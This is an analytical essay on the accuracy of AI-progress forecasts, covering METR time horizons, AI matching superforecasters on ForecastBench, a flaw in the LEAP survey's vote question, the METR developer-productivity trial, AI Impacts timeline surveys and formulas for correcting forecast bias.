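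The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is close to its average pace from 2019 to 2025. But METR's plot had more recently shown a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, 1.5 hours would become more than six by the end of the year. The panel had some warning that the slower trend was out of date. Cotra had started from that trend in her January forecast, which she gave up as too low in a March post on Planned Obsolescence.

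The experts' date for an eight-hour horizon is even harder to explain. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would take about one and a quarter doublings, or one doubling every two and a half to three years. The medians for the two questions may come from different experts, but many experts still seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

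### Have the 2026 medians been passed?

AI's 80% time horizon has almost certainly passed all three median forecasts, though METR's chart didn't yet show this in August, when Mythos Preview was still the latest model on it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads that model's 80% horizon off the chart as about four hours, which would put it above all three medians, but FRI's more exact figure is just over three hours.

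Naam also reports estimates for newer models, based on how time horizons have risen with scores on a general index of AI capability. He gives them as multiples of the task lengths that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates work out to about six to nine hours at 80% success. If they are even roughly right, AI has passed the medians for 2026 and may already be near the eight hours that experts expected in 2030.

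METR published a new version of its plot in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new results are also hard to compare with the 1.5-hour starting point the panel was given, because the mix of tasks is different.

A gap of 10% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measure. METR's estimates leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that adjusting for failed attempts would raise AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. That adjustment would have put Mythos Preview at four hours or more, above every median in the table. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version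 of the analysis, so questions about the rate of growth would be safer to score than questions about a particular number of hours.

A few faulty tasks could also change the year in which the eight-hour question resolves, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or longer.

Equal steps on the scale don't always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Systems could therefore move quickly through that range, but going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. The 80% horizon still doubled when METR added Mythos Preview, though this finding would have been a decent reason to expect slower growth in 2026.

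### Benchmark tasks and real research

The same forecasts might have been far too high if FRI had asked about everyday work at AI companies. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is about 13 times the OpenAI figure, which Naam had already adjusted upward to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

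OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same gap at lower reliability. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a success rate of about 50% on 12-hour tasks in February.

METR's explanation is that its tasks are cleaner than real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. The human times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who already knows the project. METR's November tests included work that calls for more judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

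A panelist who answered with their own job in mind could easily have forecast too short a horizon for the benchmark while judging AI's usefulness soundly. But progress on real tasks has also been quick. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Superforecasters and AI on ForecastBench

In a wave published in February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench. The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects their written reasons. Many thought AI would win early because the test contains many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. One panelist noted that so many AI systems take the test that one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance.

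In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

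These numbers don't prove parity, because a test with too little data can also fail to find a difference. The panel's question remains open, since AI has to beat the mark, not just match it. If AI beats it soon, even the date superforecasters predicted will have been more than a year too late.

ForecastBench has dataset questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices, and market questions, taken from prediction platforms. In early results, 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above them on market questions too. A few months earlier, the closest AI system had scored 0.59 on these, against the superforecasters' 0.40, where lower is better.

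Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not answered the questions AI now faces. FRI compares the two using a statistical adjustment for how hard each question is. If newer questions are easier in ways the adjustment misses, AI looks better than it is. FRI accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

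Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The complaint is reasonable, but ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which still benefits from averaging. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

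Its point about copying market prices seems more important. FRI had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price will score about as well as the market, but copying is no help on a question that has no market. Nobody has established whether the current top-scoring systems do the same.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market put it in the low 90s. That difference changes a Brier score by less than 0.01. There have also been fewer than 20 scheduled decisions since the test's starting point in November 2024, too few to show which forecaster is better.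 Metaculus runs quarterly contests in which its professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems at the same time, and Good Judgment reports that the professionals have won all of them by a large margin. These contests cover only short-term questions, but they avoid the problem of the old baseline.

### An event that just missed counting

In the ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says the suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

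FRI was right to stick to its rule. But if the forecast is used to judge how soon governments will step in, the order is evidence that the forecast of 2030 is too late. A record that lists only resolved questions would omit the order.

Most of the panel's other forecasts for 2026 can't be checked until figures are published after the year ends. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. Results like these will show whether the panel also underestimates AI's effects outside benchmarks.

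### Votes instead of probabilities

One of the panel's best-known results is hard to interpret for a different reason. In the first wave, FRI described three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario fitted best. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

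The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objects that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is also their best answer under the squared-error rule that FRI uses for scoring. Under the same assumptions, someone who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The answer equals the probability only if the expert trusts the whole panel to vote correctly, or if the panel's errors balance out. Some people also misread the question; one superforecaster on the panel has said that he gave his probability instead of a share of votes.

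FRI corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and that a vote provides something to score forecasts against. FRI also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member, who might insist on "rapid" whatever happened. It said the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that it doesn't undermine the rest of the results.

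The first defence justifies asking about votes, but not asking only about votes. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a second question, about the vote, that FRI can score. The survey would be slightly longer, but readers would know what the experts believe.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also thinks the slow scenario is too ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so people who expected less had no scenario that matched their view. FRI replies that they could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That lets them answer, but support for "slow" then includes both people who expect coffee-making robots and people who expect AI to stall.

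The problem also makes later results harder to use. In the ninth and tenth waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for many forecasts twice, once assuming slow progress and once rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for instance, gives a US life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years in the first case and 95 in the second. To combine such pairs into a single forecast, a planner needs to know how likely each scenario is, and the vote question doesn't provide that.

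## What the errors have in common and where they differ

In the five cases, forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would score on tests and how much money AI companies would earn. They overestimated AI's effect on beginners in a laboratory and on public concern.

| Case | Who forecast | How far ahead | Underestimated | Overestimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypermind, 2021–2023 | Paid online crowd | 10 months to 2 years | Scores on MATH and MMLU; video recognition, slightly | Robustness to altered images |
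| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters and domain experts | 2 to 3 years | Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY; Olympiad gold | Climate technology |
| AI in biology, 2025 | Biology and biosecurity experts, superforecasters | 5 years or more (test); months (trial) | AI's score on a virology test | Beginners' success in the laboratory with AI |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Volunteers who follow AI closely | 1 year | Four of five benchmark scores; company revenue | One coding score; public concern |
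| LEAP, 2025–2026 | Recruited experts, superforecasters, the public | 1 to 5 years | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | None yet |

Fifteen of these questions were about tests or competitions and already have a clear answer. AI beat the median forecast on 13 of them. The exceptions were robustness to altered images and SWE-bench Verified, where faulty problems may explain most of the shortfall.

### Testing the proposed causes

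Anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen, could explain the errors in the Hypermind contest, where the website displayed the current record next to each question. It could also explain why forecasts were too low on the Cybench and revenue questions in the AI Digest survey, which listed outdated starting figures. But Samotsvety's forecasters used a different tool and were even further off on MATH, so Hypermind's display can't have been the main problem there.

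The SWE-bench Verified forecast doesn't fit the anchoring explanation either. Epoch AI points out that the organisers updated the survey's reference numbers several weeks after its release. Some respondents therefore reasoned from a record of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%, yet the median forecast was too high. People who anchor on today's figure would also hardly expect public concern about technology to quadruple in a year.

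Some forecasters, such as the XPT's superforecasters, had missed a recent result (Minerva, in their case) when they first forecast the MATH score. But this can't be the main cause of the errors, because the superforecasters had revised their forecasts by October and the new ones were still too low.

Hearing the news can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress. After o3's result on FrontierMath, the Epoch AI analyst who later reviewed the AI Digest survey expected the record to pass 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and models seemed likely to solve most of those soon. The record ended the year at 40.7%. The analyst now thinks the forecast relied too much on o3 and on difficulty levels that don't match what is hard for AI. The o3 result was also less impressive than it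 looked, because o3 scored about 24% in OpenAI's own tests but at most about 19% in Epoch AI's.

Some of the misses looked worse because the forecasters' distributions were too narrow. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compares his MATH forecast for 2024 with that of the XPT's AI experts. Their medians were nearly identical, at 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus users put the chance of a score above his 95th percentile at 7% and the chance of one above theirs at 15%. He attributes the difference to practice, since most novices don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be.

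Narrow forecast distributions should produce surprises in both directions, so they can't explain why the results kept landing above the median. A few AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress, predicting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest average the tasks allow.

A better explanation for the direction of the errors is that forecasters took their base rates from fields that change more slowly than AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where the safest assumption is usually that little will change, and the same assumption worked well on most of the XPT's questions. This would explain why their forecasts were the lowest on both the AI benchmarks and the laboratory trial, which made them the least accurate on the benchmarks and the closest in the trial. It doesn't explain their errors on climate technology, because someone who expects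 little to change would not have overestimated carbon capture as badly as they did.

Forecasters also neglected trends that they could have extrapolated linearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best AI system on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and that AI systems were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that pace, they would catch up in late 2026, and the institute reported in July 2026 that they probably had. Even LEAP's most optimistic group didn't expect AI to surpass superforecasters until 2028. Surpassing them is harder than catching up, but the linear extrapolation still looks better than the panel's median forecasts.

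Extending the trend would not always have helped. When the Hypermind contest opened, the MATH record hadn't moved for months, so extending the recent trend would have meant forecasting no progress. In the AI Digest survey, many people extrapolated revenue by assuming it would grow two- to threefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual total, because growth sped up.

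AI progress itself may also have sped up. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that an index of benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected only about half that progress.

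Well-informed people also seem not to have foreseen the change. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The finding is less certain than the interval suggests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this.

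The remaining faults, in interfaces and starting figures, probably made the misses on MMLU, Cybench and revenue worse. A reader of Steinhardt's post also wondered whether Hypermind's 2023 figures included old forecasts that people had never updated. These faults are worth fixing, but they leave a large part of each miss unexplained.

### The best of many attempts

A state-of-the-art score has a feature that makes it easy to underestimate: it is the maximum over everyone who tries. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of a big jump on some test within the year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

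1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A forecaster who studies each laboratory in turn will correctly judge that a jump at that laboratory is unlikely. If they then forecast that the record won't jump, they will be wrong about two times in three.

Ordinary variation between laboratories has the same effect. Suppose the best scores of ten laboratories next year are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of ten points. The median for the highest score is 75%. A forecaster who predicts 60% is right about the typical laboratory but will probably be about 15 points too low on the record.

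Real laboratories aren't independent, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one laboratory makes a jump would fall back to 10%. But even with a strong common cause, that chance stays well above 10%. Suppose one year in three brings a general advance in methods that gives each laboratory a 24% chance of a jump, and in other years the chance is 3%. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one jump is about 49%.

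Records also never fall, even when a laboratory has a bad year or releases a worse model, so only upward surprises change them.

A group of models can solve more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified than its best member can. Epoch AI has run many models on the benchmark and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them, while the record for a single system at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

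Contests with many entrants work the same way. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the contest had hundreds of entrants and that other AI systems came second and fifth. With that many entrants, the date of the first AI win depends on how lucky the luckiest good system is, as well as on how good the average system is.

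Most of the quantities that forecasters overestimated are averages over a group rather than records. The laboratory trial and Gallup's poll each measure a share of a whole group, so one brilliant participant or one very worried voter changes the figure only a little. Forecasters who applied a single picture of AI progress to both kinds of question could easily have been too low on the records and too high on the averages.

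Robustness to altered images is also measured by the best result so far, but forecasters overestimated it. Perhaps fewer laboratories were working seriously on it. If each laboratory had a 10% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 65% with ten laboratories but only 19% with two. Revenue is a clearer exception, because forecasters badly underestimated it even though it is a total rather than a maximum.

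### Were the forecasters right about usefulness?

AI companies work hard to raise their benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a new model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. A company can improve a model's test scores much more than its usefulness, so forecasters who expected slow progress may have underestimated the scores without underestimating how useful AI would become.

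The OSWorld forecasts support this objection. Respondents who expected a low score argued that computer tasks require a model to understand what is on the screen, which language models do poorly. But Epoch AI points out that AI can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. These respondents may have been right about the weakness and still forecast too low a score, because the test depended on it less than they thought.

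Treating a test result as a real-world result can also make forecasters look worse than they were. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated "uplift", or how much AI helps people who lack the relevant skills. If this is the virology survey, its best-known error concerned AI's score on a test it took alone. The laboratory trial did measure uplift, and forecasters overestimated it.

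The trial is also a problem for the objection that forecasters were simply cautious and that benchmarks were an unfair test of their judgment. If they had judged usefulness well, their forecast for beginners with AI would have been close to the result, but it was about five times too high.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. Cotra's errors in that survey also went against his theory. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that the conventional wisdom is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world usefulness, but her benchmark forecasts were mostly too high, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was little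 more than half the actual figure.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because customers may pay for tools that they only hope will save them time. Time saved would be a better measure.

### METR's trial with software developers

METR did this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

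The developers listed 246 real tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, each taking about two hours. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were defined first, splitting one job into several or padding the code with AI couldn't make the developers look more productive. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

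The researchers also collected forecasts from economists and machine learning experts, who knew the study's design. The table gives each forecast and result as the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it. The last two rows come from METR's follow-up study.

| | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 61 | – |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 | – |
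| Developers' forecast | 76 | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Measured later, returning developers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Measured later, new developers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it made the work slower. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity. In METR's investigation of Anthropic, staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

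Respondents to Anthropic-style polls lose no money by being wrong, but Becker and colleagues paid the experts in the trial up to $50 for an accurate forecast. Under their squared-error rule, a forecast of a 39% cut in time would have earned about $18, and a forecast of no effect about $49.

The experts had some basis for their forecasts, since earlier studies had found that AI sped up coding by 21% and 56%. But those studies used artificial tasks. In one, programmers had to build a very basic web server, which is a kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data. The experts may therefore have taken their base rates from work that was much easier for AI than maintaining a large, mature project. Here, a poor choice of base rate would have made forecasts too high instead of too low.

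Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. They also warn that the result is specific to its setting. A trial with 16 experts working on code they know extremely well doesn't show how AI affects a new employee or a small project.

The trial also went out of date quickly. METR started a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took about 18% less time with AI and the new ones about 4% less, though neither result rules out a slowdown.

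METR considers even these figures unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users didn't take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. And some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

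The developers' original forecast of 76 minutes is well inside the later interval for returning developers, and the experts' forecasts are at its edge. Forecasters may therefore have been roughly right about how much AI would help but expected that help about a year too early. On most of the benchmark questions, they expected progress to come later than it did.

### How far this is a systematic bias

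A bias is systematic if forecasts miss in the same direction more often than luck would explain. If the 15 test and competition questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see 13 or more results above their medians only about once in 270 tries.

But the questions are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. If the 15 outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as about two independent outcomes, and it would not be unusual for two outcomes to both land above the median.

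That is probably an overcorrection. The same surprises affect many questions within one contest, but calibrated forecasters should already know about one contest's surprises when they enter the next. The Hypermind contest's first year, the XPT's benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey cover separate periods, so their errors should be nearly unrelated. In all three, most of the test results were above the median forecast. That would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a bias.

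The size of the misses is stronger evidence. In Hypermind's contest, the MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 95th percentile, and in the XPT, three of the four AI results were above the superforecasters' 90th. Even if we count each contest as a single outcome, two unrelated outcomes should both land in the top tenth only about once in a hundred tries if the forecasts were well calibrated. The AI Digest survey adds little because its benchmark misses were mostly small.

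The choice of questions limits how far the finding extends. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track something like the worldview behind AI 2027, and about half of it is about benchmarks related to AI research. Steinhardt's group had itself created MATH. People who run these contests tend to pick tests on which they expect interesting progress, and they rarely ask about abilities that nobody is working on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* similarly criticizes forecasting platforms for favoring subjects that competitive forecasters enjoy. Forecasters were still wrong about MATH, but we can't assume the same error for AI abilities in general.

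The shared trend also makes it hard to tell insight from a lucky bet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025. If they pick a winner for the presidential election and make all their other forecasts consistent with that result, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of coming first than a calibrated forecaster. Someone who assumed rapid progress on every AI question between 2021 and 2025 would have done well for the same reason, whether or not they had good grounds for the assumption.

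Forecasters can be accurate overall and still be biased in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

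"Systematic bias" therefore fairly describes how superforecasters and general crowds forecast language-model benchmarks between 2021 and 2024. The term is harder to justify for AI specialists, whose XPT forecasts were too low but mostly within the normal range. Forecasts of AI's usefulness show no consistent bias, since forecasters overestimated it in two trials but underestimated revenue from customers.

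## Whether scoring has corrected the bias

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores were much more accurate in 2025 than in 2022. Forecasters may have learned from being scored, or the newer surveys may have attracted people who already expected fast progress. An analyst can also adjust a biased forecast without the forecaster learning anything. The difference matters to anyone who wants a forecast for 2030. If forecasters learn, a panel should become more reliable every year. If surveys have only found better forecasters, planners have to keep those people and hope they stay more accurate than others. An adjustment works only if next year's error resembles last year's.

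There is little evidence that forecasters have learned from being scored. Steinhardt forecast well after the results of Hypermind's first year surprised him, but on only two questions. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH but missed badly again on MMLU. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were mostly too high for 2025 and too low for 2026. The AI Digest survey's medians were good, but they are evidence about the selection of forecasters rather than about learning.

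### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In each round, respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. The definition is similar to the one in the AI Digest survey but covers every task, not only cognitive ones. A separate question covers when machines could take over every occupation.

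| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which notes that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop were due to time passing, so the predicted date moved by 19 years. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, likewise called the forecast about eight years shorter than in 2016, although the predicted date had moved by only one or two years.

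Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers, so the wider pool doesn't explain the shift. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys may explain it.

The surveys don't follow the same people from one round to the next, and only 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. They can show that opinion in the field changed, but not that any particular researcher learned. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) comes closer to showing that, because it describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered in 2016. It found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016.

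The wording of the question affects the forecasts as much as the revisions do. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning thousands of answers into one date requires several judgement calls, such as which curve to fit to each person's answers. But even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in the 2022 survey, so the researchers do seem to have changed their minds.

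Survey respondents made their biggest revision on a question that may take decades to score. They revised their forecasts for nearer milestones much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

Some of the 2022 forecasts proved too late almost immediately. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in about 2027, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists that milestone as achieved in 2021. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey and seems to have reached several other milestones that respondents had placed about five years away. In 2023, respondents moved the Python date to about 2025, which was closer but still too late. AI Impacts had kept every task from its 2016 list, including any that AI could already do, so some of these errors were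 about existing capabilities. A short briefing on current systems might have corrected those errors better than years of scoring.

The forecasts from 2016 had held up better. Levermore (2023) scored the median forecasts for narrow tasks and judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then, compared with the ten that had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every development to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every development 1.5 times sooner. Asterisk's list has misses in both directions. The Python milestone came five years early, while AI still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans, which the experts had forecast for mid-2021. Levermore counted only milestones that someone had met publicly, and he published in the month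 OpenAI announced GPT-4, so later results may show that the experts underestimated progress overall.

Researchers' estimates of the danger from AI rose later than their expectations of progress did. In both 2022 and 2023, they gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median rose to 10% in 2024.

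### The same panelists, nine months later

LEAP is better for studying learning because it can ask the same people the same question again. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026.

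| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the increase. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, closing roughly half the gap between the two groups. Given the superforecasters' results in the XPT, a correction should move them in this direction.

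About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The institute also asked when AGI would arrive, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists, and the median expert answer was 2050. It reported no earlier answers to that question, so the 2050 median can't show whether experts revised their forecasts.

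On Metaculus, the expected dates for general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026. This doesn't strictly contradict the change in the panel's forecasts, because the panel's question is about impact and the Metaculus questions are about arrival. But the two changes together make it harder to believe that forecasters everywhere are correcting the same mistake. Metaculus has reviewed its record on 64 yes/no questions and 88 numerical questions about AI that have resolved. Its users' dates for general AI can't be scored this way until a system meets the criteria or enough of those dates have passed without one.

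### Why a revision isn't yet an improvement

AI researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. The revision shows that they responded to something, but only the outcome can show whether it made their forecast more accurate. For example, it will have improved the forecast if the technology arrives in 2035 but worsened it if the technology arrives in 2080.

Forecasters can raise a forecast while expecting slower progress, so an upward revision doesn't by itself show that they have learned to expect more. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU rose from 57.1% for June 2022 to 72.5% for June 2023, but the record had meanwhile risen from about 50% to 67.5%. The crowd had expected a gain of seven points in the first year and, after seeing a gain of about 18, expected only five more in the second.

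LEAP's superforecasters may have done something similar. In the wave when they raised their estimates of AI's impact, they also made the forecast for METR's time horizon that AI had nearly reached before the survey closed.

People who make full use of their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. If AI researchers expect their dates to move five years earlier in the next survey, they should move them now. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in all three revisions, which suggests that researchers respond too slowly to new evidence. However, three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and the first AI Impacts revision was only a year.

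A proper test of whether forecasters learn from their errors requires forecasts from the same people before and after a miss is scored, and enough new outcomes to score the later forecasts. LEAP could provide such a test by the end of its three years. The Hypermind contest nearly did, but only the MATH and MMLU benchmarks have usable results for both of its first two years.

### Correcting the forecasts by formula

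If forecasters don't correct themselves, perhaps someone else can do it for them. The obvious method is to compare the progress they expected last year with the progress that happened, and to stretch this year's forecast by the same factor:

corrected forecast = current record + k × (forecast − current record)

Here k is last year's actual gain divided by the gain forecasters expected. An analyst in July 2022 could have calculated k from Hypermind's first-year results and applied it to the medians for June 2023.

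| | MMLU | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain, first year | 7.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Actual gain, first year | 17.5 points | 43.4 points |
| k | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Record, July 2022 | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| Median forecast for June 2023 | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Corrected forecast | 80% | 154% |
| Result | 86.4% | 69.6% |

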